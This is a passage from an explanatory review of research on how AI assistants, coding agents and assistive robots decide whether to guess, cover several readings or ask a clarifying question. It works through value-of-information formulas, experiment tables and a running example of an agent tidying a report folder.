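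An agent can also hedge by preparing alternative plans without carrying any of them out. The folder agent could list the drafts to archive and, separately, the duplicates to delete, then let the user pick one list. This works well for one ambiguity with two or three readings. But three independent choices with two options each give eight combinations, and comparing eight plans is more work than answering three questions.

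### Doing the work that readings share

The fork's downward turn was useful because every bite required it. Requests in language often have a shared part as well, and Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, showed how to find it in computer code. Their system has a language model write several continuations of an unfinished program and treats each one as something the programmer might want. It then looks for the suggestion *s* with the highest average usefulness:

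average usefulness of *s* = (1/*K*) × Σ *u*(*g*ₖ, *s*)

Here *K* is the number of sampled continuations, *g*ₖ is one of them, and *u* measures how much editing the suggestion would save someone who wanted *g*ₖ. This is the hindsight formula, except that it maximises usefulness instead of minimising a cost function, uses samples instead of a list of goals, and has no later steps to plan for.

The system can also mark parts of a suggestion as unsure. In a simple example from Johnson and colleagues, a correct piece of code earns 1 point if unmarked and 0.7 if marked, because the programmer has to check it. A wrong piece loses 1 point if unmarked and 0.3 if marked. If a piece is right with probability *p*, its expected score is 2*p* − 1 unmarked and *p* − 0.3 marked. So the system should leave the piece unmarked when *p* is above 0.7, mark it when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, and omit it when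 *p* is below 0.3.

On three programming tasks, Johnson and colleagues' method gave a better balance of right and wrong code than rules based on the probabilities of individual words and symbols. However, the method depends on how varied the sampled continuations are. If they all contain the same wrong assumption, the system will present it as certain.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of what comes next. For each training example, they took a program and kept the longest continuation whose probability under a language model was high enough. The assistant learned to finish the routine code and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. Code that can be predicted without knowing the goal is roughly the code that most goals require, so the assistant can do this shared work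 without listing possible interpretations of the request.

In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited in length. The trained one was preferred by 78% of them. It made suggestions less often, and they were about half as long. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

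The study can't rule out that people liked the suggestions just because they were shorter. In simulations, however, an untrained assistant with a tighter length limit had about the same acceptance rate with two of the three models tested, and solved fewer problems. The evidence is modest, since all the tasks came from programming contests, but it is some of the most direct we have that people like an assistant to stop where their possible intentions diverge.

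The folder agent can start by reading all the files, which helps under all three interpretations of the request and changes nothing in the folder. Archiving requires the dates of the drafts, deleting duplicates requires comparing file contents, and sorting requires knowing what each file is about. The agent may also find that there are no exact duplicates, which would make it much less likely that the user wanted duplicates deleted. Reading does take time, and some files may be private, so it counts as a hedge only if the delay and the privacy risk are small under every interpretation.

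### A stated assumption is still a guess

An assistant can also write "I'm assuming you want the old drafts archived" and proceed. The action that follows suits only one reading of the request, so this isn't a hedge, but stating the guess helps the user correct it. How much it helps depends on how easily the user can go back. Redoing a two-line answer takes almost no effort, but after a long research report the agent may have to start again.

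Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this problem in deep-research agents, which search the web and scholarly papers and then write a long report with citations. They collected cases in which three junior researchers had rephrased a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information, usually about the scope of the question, its precise terms or the kind of answer wanted. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and observed how three agents responded.

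These are the responses to the versions with all such details removed. Each range spans the lowest to highest figures across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

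The agents' most common response in almost every setting was to miss the problem. Their reports met between 26% and 65% fewer of the original question's requirements, depending on the agent and benchmark, yet their citations were about as accurate as before. A user would have seen a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question. When Wen and colleagues removed the surgical context from a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood from the lungs.

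Gathering information is a hedge only if the results can change what the agent does next. The agents also searched more widely when details were missing, but they made no greater use of the results in later searches. More of their search terms came from neither the question nor any retrieved document, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were filling the gaps from their training.

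In three of the four kinds of test, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because the agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and the scores did not count the user's chance to object. Still, these agents mostly did not ask the user about the gaps they noticed, though an agent that sees such a gap before starting long research is in a good position to do so.

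One of their examples shows that a real hedge can also fail. The original question was about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey, and the changed version was about "a fungus". DR Tulu discussed two kinds of fungal structure, so it covered more than one reading. But the report no longer centred on the species named in the original question, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

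### Guess, cover both or ask

An assistant that can guess, cover several readings or ask still needs a rule for choosing. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one on an explicit reward:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

The assistant's input includes a penalty α for each question and a penalty β for each word. Someone who hates being interrupted might have a high α, and a driver listening to a voice assistant might have a high β.

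Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Answering one takes 40 words and answering both takes 90. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each word subtracts β, and asking a question subtracts α but always reveals which reading the user meant. Guessing the likelier one then scores 0.6 − 40β on average, answering both scores 1 − 90β, and asking first scores 1 − α − 40β.

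| Cost per question (α) | Cost per word (β) | Guess | Answer both | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.76 | Answer both |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Ask first |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Guess |

The belief is the same in every row, and only the penalties differ. Answering both is better than asking whenever the penalty for 50 extra words is smaller than the penalty for one question. Asking is better than guessing whenever the penalty for a question is below 0.4, the probability that the guess would be wrong.

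Berant and colleagues trained the assistant by self-play. One copy of a nine-billion-parameter model played a user who knew the intended reading, and another played the assistant, which could ask at most one question. For each request, they generated 192 conversations with varying penalties. They worked out which sequence of actions, such as asking and then giving a single answer, earned the highest average reward across the readings. Averaging kept them from rewarding lucky guesses. They trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process three times.

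They tested it on general-knowledge questions (AmbigQA) and on questions about financial documents (PACIFIC). These are the results for the ambiguous questions, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Policy | AmbigQA accuracy | AmbigQA reward | PACIFIC accuracy | PACIFIC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 14.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 42.4 |
| Always cover several readings | 15.7 | −46.5 | 54.6 | −21.4 |
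| Always ask | 16.3 | −9.6 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Untrained, with the costs in its instructions | 16.2 | −34.5 | 55.3 | 11.5 |
| Trained | 19.9 | 6.6 | 65.7 | 54.3 |

The trained assistant had the highest accuracy and reward on both sets. It asked fewer clarifying questions when the penalty for asking was higher, covered fewer readings when the penalty for words was higher, and adjusted sensibly to penalties that were not used in training. Telling the untrained model about the penalties was not enough to produce the same behavior. On the general-knowledge questions, it even asked for clarification more often as the penalty for asking rose.

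Covering several readings scores very poorly in this table, mostly because of the penalties. Berant and colleagues deducted up to 5 points per word, and at that rate 20 words cancel out a perfect answer. They chose the penalties to make the assistant adaptable and did not measure them on real users. Accuracy is a better measure of the strategy itself. Covering several readings improved accuracy over guessing by only one or two points, while asking improved it by two points on one dataset and ten on the other. Even so, the trained assistant covered several readings for 18% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and 15% in PACIFIC, where the penalties made that worthwhile.

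The reward also lacks a term for damage, so an agent's wrong deletion would count the same as any other wrong answer. Such a term is easy to write down, but choosing its value is harder, as is choosing values for α and β. Berant and colleagues supplied both as numbers and left inferring them from users' preferences or feedback to future work.

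## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Javdani and colleagues' feeding robot never asks people which bite they want. It chooses actions by hindsight optimization, which assumes that the goal will be known one step later, so asking has a downside and no benefit.

Suppose the folder agent assigns a 70% probability to the user wanting old drafts archived and 30% to the user wanting duplicates deleted. A right result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Archiving the drafts immediately scores 0.7. The formula assumes the agent will know the goal by the next step whatever it does, so asking scores 0.9 and doing nothing scores 1. The agent therefore does nothing, and at the next step the same calculation gives the same result while the user waits for a reply.

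Javdani and colleagues knew about this limit and accepted it because a person steering an arm constantly supplies evidence about their goal. When the best movement depends on the goal, people with different goals push in different directions, so the robot gets evidence when it needs it. They also worried that, to gather information, the robot would have to move the hand to wherever the person's next push would reveal the most, which might be far from the food. They cite earlier studies suggesting that people get frustrated when a system uses them as a source of answers.

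This part of the method doesn't transfer to a chat assistant, which has to work out what a question is worth.

### Robots that ask

Other roboticists have built robots that do seek information about the user's goal. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), the user decides when the robot does this. People steered a robot arm with either a joystick, which had five control modes, or three switches in a headrest, which had seven. When the user pressed a button, the robot switched to the mode in which their next movement would reveal most about the goal. To find that mode, it simulated a movement in both directions along every axis, projected how its probabilities for the possible goals would change, and scored how clearly the leading goal would stand out from the others. The switch works as a wordless question, which the user answers by moving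 the arm.

Eight people tried the system on two tasks, reaching for an object and pouring out a cup before setting it down. They needed significantly fewer button presses with the head switches. With the joystick, they changed modes less often, but their requests for help offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly, and the success rate was a little lower with the feature (92.5% of trials, against 97.9% without it). Participants overwhelmingly preferred having it, but only half called it user-friendly. The robot took more than two seconds to choose a mode, and people often requested one and then switched away without using it. Gopinath and Argall suspect that some did not understand how their own movements could help the robot.

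Robots that take spoken or written instructions usually decide for themselves when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gave an early rule for this in a system called KnowNo. A language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, using either one should look plausible, and the robot should ask.

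It is hard to decide which options are plausible when the model's probabilities may be wrong. Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a probability cut-off from recorded cases. They collected 400 scenarios with known right answers and noted the probability the model gave to the right option in each. If the right option got at least 0.2 in about 85% of them, then 0.2 is roughly the cut-off for a robot that should succeed 85% of the time. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off and asks if more than one is left. The guaranteed success rate holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, because its mistakes lower the cut-off and make the robot ask more. The system needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with a Google model.

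When a real robot arm sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. A simpler rule tuned to the same success rate asked for help on 72% of steps, while KnowNo asked on 58%. That is a useful reduction, but KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials.

KnowNo's guarantee holds on average over scenarios like the recorded ones, and only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot moves the wrong block or microwaves the metal bowl.

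Later work relaxed the assumption that the robot can do whatever it has chosen. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, and a model matches these outcomes to the instruction. If several fit, the robot asks a question. If none fits, it asks the person to step in and correct the movement, which takes them far more effort than answering a question. In ambiguous scenarios, this did 30% better than earlier systems that accepted the model's choice without checking it. A software agent without permission to delete files is in a similar position to a robot with no suitable movement, and asking which files to delete would only waste the user's time.

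A robot can also look again before it asks. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot chooses whether to take another camera view, ask the person, or commit to a target. Another view can reveal a hidden object but not a preference the person never stated. Similarly, by reading the report folder, the agent can find out whether two files are identical but not whether the user minds losing one.

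He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained the decision to ask. Their household robot spends several days in simulation with a simulated person. Every hour it either acts on its guess or asks, about the person's overall intention or about the specific task, until it has used up its daily allowance of questions. The main version learned from these rewards, where *c* is the cost of a question:

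| | A question was needed | No question was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Act without asking | −1 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that acting without asking would go wrong and *c* is the penalty for asking, the average reward is *p* − *c* for asking and 1 − 2*p* for acting. Asking is therefore better when *p* exceeds (1 + *c*)/3, which is 37% for a penalty of 0.1. This threshold is high for such a small penalty because a needless question earns −0.1 instead of 1, even though the robot could still do the right thing after hearing the answer. He et al. also trained a version that asks when the estimated need for a question exceeds the penalty for an interruption divided by the penalty for a mistake. If a mistake is ten times as bad as an interruption, that threshold is 10%.

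Robots that could ask questions generally understood the person better than robots that could not, but asking more did not reliably lead to better help. A version guided only by prompt instructions asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. The two trained versions described above were accurate with fewer questions, often asking less as they gathered more history. These results come from tests with a simulated person whose reply replaced the robot's guess with the truth, which makes questions look more useful than they would be in a real kitchen.

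### What an answer is worth

Gopinath and Argall's robot judges a control mode by the shape of the resulting belief, and KnowNo counts the options that are left. Neither calculates how much an answer would improve what the robot does. The value of information is exactly this, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting:

value of information = E[max_*a* *V*(*a* | answer)] − max_*a* *V*(*a*)

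- *V*(*a*) is the expected value of action *a* under the present belief.
- *V*(*a* | answer) is its expected value once the answer has changed the belief.
- max_*a* picks the best action in each case.
- E averages over the answers that the user might give, weighted by how probable they are.

If two readings of a request have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the best action now has an expected value of 0.7, and the best action after a clear answer has a value of 1. The information is worth 0.3, so the agent should ask if the burden of asking is less than that. Leaving that burden aside, the information can't have negative value, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Its value is zero if the same action is best whatever the user replies.

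Reducing uncertainty is a different aim, and it can lead the agent to ask the wrong question. Suppose the agent is sure that the user wants the old drafts archived, but can't tell whether the user is tidying up for themselves or for a colleague who is taking over. If both are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and one question would remove all of it. But the answer has no value if the agent would archive the drafts either way.

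Suppose the agent is also 90% sure that Ana's drafts should go to the archive with the rest. The entropy is only 0.33 nats. But if wrongly archiving them does 5 units of harm and wrongly leaving them does 1, the agent's best choice without asking is to archive them, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An answer would eliminate that expected loss. An agent that chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty would therefore ask about the colleague, even though asking about Ana's drafts would lead to a better expected result.

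### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR around the value of information. Berant and colleagues' assistant learned in training when a question pays, whereas REVOIR works it out afresh for every request and needs no training. In its question-answering version, each turn goes like this:

1. **Belief.** A language model proposes five readings of the request and weights them.
2. **Value of acting.** The model drafts an answer and scores, from 0 to 1, how well it would serve a user with each reading. REVOIR averages these scores using the weights and subtracts the cost of the answer to the user.
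3. **Value of asking.** The model proposes five questions. For each question it simulates the replies of five users, one per reading, updates the belief after each reply, drafts a new answer and scores it. REVOIR averages the results, subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, and keeps the best question.
4. **Comparison.** If the best question has a higher value than acting, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it gives the answer.

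If the user can object to a wrong answer, acting also provides information. REVOIR then adds the value of a second attempt after a correction, multiplied by the chance that a correction will be needed. It estimates this chance as 1 minus the probability of the most likely reading. For the folder agent, which assigns its readings 57%, 34% and 9%, the chance would be 43%.

This simulation takes computation. On the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the REVOIR setting that used the least computation still processed about four times as much text per request as ReAct, a common method in which a model reasons step by step and then chooses whether to ask or answer.

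### What the experiments found

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous general-knowledge questions. Another language model played a user with one reading of the question in mind, and a judge model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant's answer ended the conversation in one condition, while in the other the user could correct it and get a new one.

Besides ReAct, they compared REVOIR with a version of itself that maximizes information gain, and with a rule that keeps asking until entropy falls below a threshold. REVOIR and the information-gain version also had a word budget, which set how long messages could be before they cost anything. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B:

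| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score (answer final) | Questions + corrections (user can correct) | Score (user can correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
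| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Direct answer, no questions | 0 | 0.495 | n/a | n/a |

The scores are close together. A model that rephrased the reference answer scored 0.619, which left little room to improve on a direct answer. REVOIR's advantage on this model is mostly that it asks fewer questions. With the smallest budget, it nearly matched ReAct's score while asking half as many, and the methods designed only to increase certainty kept asking long after the answers had stopped improving.

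Once the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget, while the other main methods asked more at most settings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections), which is true at six of the seven budgets they tried. At the smallest budget, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

The advantage was clearer with the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. When the answer was final, REVOIR gave more correct answers than every variant of ReAct. The two uncertainty-based methods were nearly as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

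When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, the model asked for very few clarifications above the "low" level. Correctness improved only a little, and not steadily. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to their own interpretation of the question. These were small, inexpensive models, so the strongest current ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reasoning will resolve ambiguity.

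Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best without asking clarifying questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the television versions. Such answers beat every interactive method when the model used more than minimal reasoning. The judge didn't penalize length, so a user in a hurry might rank these answers lower.

The second experiment used cooking tasks in a text-based simulated household. The user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score was the share of preferences that the assistant met. REVOIR met 49.5% of them for types of users it had no examples of. This was about as many as an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR asked about one-eleventh as many questions. Its score rose to 56.0% when its prompt contained examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to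 ask clarifying questions met about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR achieved these results even though it had to ask all its questions before it started planning, while the other methods could ask as they went.

### Cheap corrections and lasting damage

The example of the folder agent, whose two readings of the request have probabilities of 70% and 30%, shows why the chance of a correction matters so much. A right result is again worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Asking first is therefore worth 0.9 in every row below, provided the user answers clearly.

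| Situation | Value of acting on the likelier reading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting ends the exchange | 0.7 | Ask |
| The user can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.15 | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.955 | Act |
| The mistake also does damage worth 2 | 0.955 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.355 | Ask |

The agent's belief is the same in every row, with a 0.3 probability of a mistake. The agent should ask if the loss from asking is less than that probability times the loss from a mistake. The loss from a mistake is 1 in the first row, 0.15 in the second and 2.15 in the third, so the agent should ask if the loss from asking is below 0.3, 0.045 and 0.645 respectively.

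Even a small amount of harm can make asking the better choice. In the second row, acting is better by only 0.055, and a wrong guess that did harm worth about 0.18, less than a fifth of the value of a right result, would cancel that advantage. An agent can sometimes avoid having to ask by making a wrong guess easy to undo. It can move duplicates to a holding folder instead of deleting them, for example, but it has no similar option when emailing a client.

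Easy correction also doesn't help if the user doesn't notice the mistake. If unnoticed mistakes stay wrong, acting is better than asking only when the user catches more than about 78% of the agent's wrong guesses. In Poelitz and colleagues' study of puzzle pieces, people who got a precise description but no warning rejected only 43% of the wrong placements. At that rate, acting would be worth 0.81 and the agent should ask, even though every mistake is easy to correct.

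REVOIR's experiments cover the first two situations but not the third. A wrong answer or an unmet preference earned less reward, but nothing the assistant did could leave the user worse off. The framework can account for such harm, but it is an open question whether REVOIR would estimate it well enough to protect a user's files.

### Where the rule is weak

The comparison is reliable only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. In the same puzzle study, GPT-4.1 was 97% confident on average but 53% accurate. An assistant that trusted the 97% would value a perfect answer at 0.03 and would not ask if the penalty for asking were 0.1, even though the answer was really worth 0.47. KnowNo addresses this problem directly by using recorded cases, and a similar method could probably improve REVOIR's weights, as long as new requests resemble the old ones.

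REVOIR also plans only one question ahead. It can ask again on the next turn, but it evaluates each question as if it will act right after the answer. Some questions are useful only in pairs. Suppose deleting the old drafts is worth 1 if there is a backup *and* Ana has finished with them, and −2 otherwise, while leaving them alone is worth 0. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. If the agent learns only that there is a backup, deleting still has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so it should leave the drafts alone. The same is true if it learns only that Ana has finished. Each question therefore has zero value by itself, and a one-step planner asks neither.

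With both answers, however, the agent could delete the drafts in the one case out of four where this is safe, for an average gain of 0.25. If each question subtracts 0.05 from the gain and the agent asks the second only after a "yes" to the first, the average net gain is 0.175. Asking both questions in one message would solve this example, but a person or a program has to come up with that combination.

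The penalties for asking are guesses as well. In the question-answering experiment, a message was penalized only if it exceeded the word budget, so a short question had no penalty however much it interrupted the user. In the household experiment, each question carried a penalty of 0.0005, where meeting every preference scored 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose such a low penalty because the methods they compared REVOIR with didn't take penalties into account. They also tested how much the ranking of methods depended on the penalty. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR had the best trade-off whenever the penalty per clarification was above 0.008 points of correctness, or 0.002 if the user could correct answers. When the penalty is close to zero, methods that ask more or generate more candidate answers can do better.

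Both experiments used simulated users, who answer patiently and check every answer against a fixed intention. When the researchers had the simulated user brush off a fifth of the requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", their main findings still held. In the worked example, an agent that gets no information from one reply in five should value asking at 0.84 instead of 0.9. Asking is still better than a final guess, but its lower value makes acting first more attractive when mistakes are easy to correct.

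The frustration that Javdani and colleagues mention is harder to quantify. They took the point from earlier studies and did not test it. They were concerned that a robot might pull the arm off course to learn something, whereas a typed question doesn't change the user's files. Gopinath and Argall's participants were mostly happy to supply information when they had chosen the moment themselves, though a study of eight people isn't conclusive. Irritation probably builds up over a conversation, and neither He and colleagues' fixed penalty per question nor REVOIR's word budget allows for that. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for the first question and rises by 0.1 with each further one. An agent that faces a series of separate 70:30 choices, where a wrong guess is final, should then ask about only two of them, because asking a third question is no better than guessing.

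## Choosing what to ask and when in a long task

In a long task, an agent has to choose when to ask as well as what to ask. A chat assistant that misreads a question wastes one answer, but an agent that misreads a task keeps working, and every later step may depend on the mistake. Suppose the folder agent sorts the drafts by date, renames them to match and updates the links in the spreadsheet, and only then learns that the user wanted them sorted by project. The user's answer is less useful than it would have been at the start, because the agent must first undo three steps.

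### What an answer is worth later on

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this loss as an upper bound:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

- VOI(*t*) is the value of information if the agent learns the missing fact at point *t*.
- VOI(0) is the value of learning it before the first action.
- *C*(*t*) is the agent's commitment, the fraction of its actions up to *t* that depend on the missing fact.

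If the fact was worth 0.4 at the start and commitment has reached 0.6, learning it now is worth at most 0.16. It may be worth less, because fitting late information into half-finished work can cause errors. In one task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled what they had written, and the resulting rounding and formatting errors sometimes left the report with a lower score than if nobody had told them.

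Commitment, *C*(*t*), would work better as the share of the work depending on the missing fact that the agent has already done, rather than the share of its actions so far that depended on that fact. Suppose the folder agent opens ten files and then moves them, and only the moves depend on what the user wants. Under the current definition, *C*(*t*) is only 0.5 after all 20 actions, so the bound would allow the answer to keep half its value even though the work is finished. If the agent had moved a file first, *C*(*t*) would have been 1 after that single action, and the answer would have been worthless. Under the revised definition, *C*(*t*) is zero while the agent reads, 0.5 after five moves and 1 at the end.

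The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, which is true of sending an email but not of moving a file. Gulati and colleagues never measured *C*(*t*). They used the idea to predict that information about the goal would lose value quickly, since the goal shapes everything that follows, and that information about inputs, such as which database to use, would lose value more slowly.

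### The timing experiment

To test this, they used 84 tasks from *LHAW*, in which Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from complete instructions. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code).

The agents could not ask questions, so a message supplied the missing detail at a set point, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The agent had the detail from the start in one further condition and never got it in another. The experiment had more than 6,000 runs, with three attempts per condition and up to four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2).

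The scores below are the proportion of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
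| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. Information about inputs still helped somewhat until about halfway. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to find the right data by exploring.

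The reported contrast between the two kinds of information is weaker than it sounds. At 30%, the goal still added 0.10 to the score, while the input added only 0.03. At 50%, they added 0.04 and 0.03. The input curve looks flatter mainly because its value was lower to begin with, and it had already lost almost half of that value by the 10% mark.

The paper's summary also states that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. This held for inputs on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro even information that arrived 90% of the way through was associated with a higher score than no information. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code and rerun the tests, so its earlier steps commit it to less. Another is that some of these tasks took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. The samples are also small, with 12 to 31 task-model combinations per cell.

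On TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no measurable difference to success, because the agents mostly failed even with full instructions. But they wasted more work when the information came later. Of the actions they took before receiving it, the share that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% when it arrived 10% of the way through the task to 22% when it arrived 90% of the way through. These figures overstate the waste, because some of those actions were useful exploration.

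Early information clearly helps, then, and on short tool-using tasks the useful period can be very short. The experiment doesn't support a universal deadline.

### When the models chose the moment

In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. They were warned in their instructions that critical information might be missing and told to ask for it.

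| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | n/a |

Newer models have since replaced all three. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of them asked at the best time, which is right if the MCP-Atlas results apply. But the sessions used tasks from the one benchmark where the timing of goal information had no visible effect. They also describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, an odd verdict on a model that asked in half of its sessions when every task had something missing. (Agents can sometimes work out the missing detail for themselves, so silence was not always a mistake.)

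Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked later and less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded in 11% of its sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. The models differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence about their questions, but it does suggest that good timing alone is not enough. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) treats timing and wording as separate skills. One fixed model drafts both a question and an answer, and a second component learns only which to send.

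### Gaps that appear during the work

Even if early information is best, an agent often can't ask everything it needs to before it starts. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and most of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts exploring. A request to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database seems clear until the agent finds that nobody has defined "quick".

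On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and the business rules, but 11% when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the instructions.

This fits with the timing experiment if "early" means before the agent commits to an action, rather than soon after the task starts. Opening files doesn't depend on the missing fact, so it takes time but doesn't make the answer less useful. The folder agent should therefore read first and ask before it changes anything. By then it may have found that Ana edited one of the drafts yesterday, which would let it ask a better question than it could have at the start.

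### Three ways to count a needless question

LHAW, HiL-Bench and *AM-BENCH*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), all make complete tasks incomplete, but they would reward different agents.

| Benchmark | What it changes | Who answers the agent | How it counts needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW | Removes one or two details of the goal, constraints, inputs or context | A simulated user | Divides the gain in success by the number of questions; a judge model also labels excessive asking |
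| HiL-Bench | Makes three to five details missing, ambiguous or contradictory | A model that gives an answer only if the question targets a planted gap | They lower the agent's score for asking |
| AM-Bench | Makes the goal, context or constraints ambiguous, or removes them | Nobody | It doesn't |

HiL-Bench's score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about):

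Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores only 14.5%. The formula ignores timing, so a question asked after the agent has built the wrong thing counts as much as one asked early enough to prevent the mistake.

LHAW's gain per question has a different weakness, because it can give a higher score to an agent that asks too little. On MCP-Atlas, access to a simulated user raised the share of tasks solved by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions, so the measure rightly scores it higher there. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing. Most users would probably accept GPT-5.2's extra questions.

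Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the instructions described a user sitting ready to answer, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Compared with working alone, the share of intermediate goals it reached rose by 26 points with the available user and 17 points with the executive. So the model responded to the stated burden of asking, but the executive got a less complete result.

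A smaller finding is that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" sometimes hurt agents' performance more than deleting it, because they guessed confidently when an obvious omission might have prompted them to ask.

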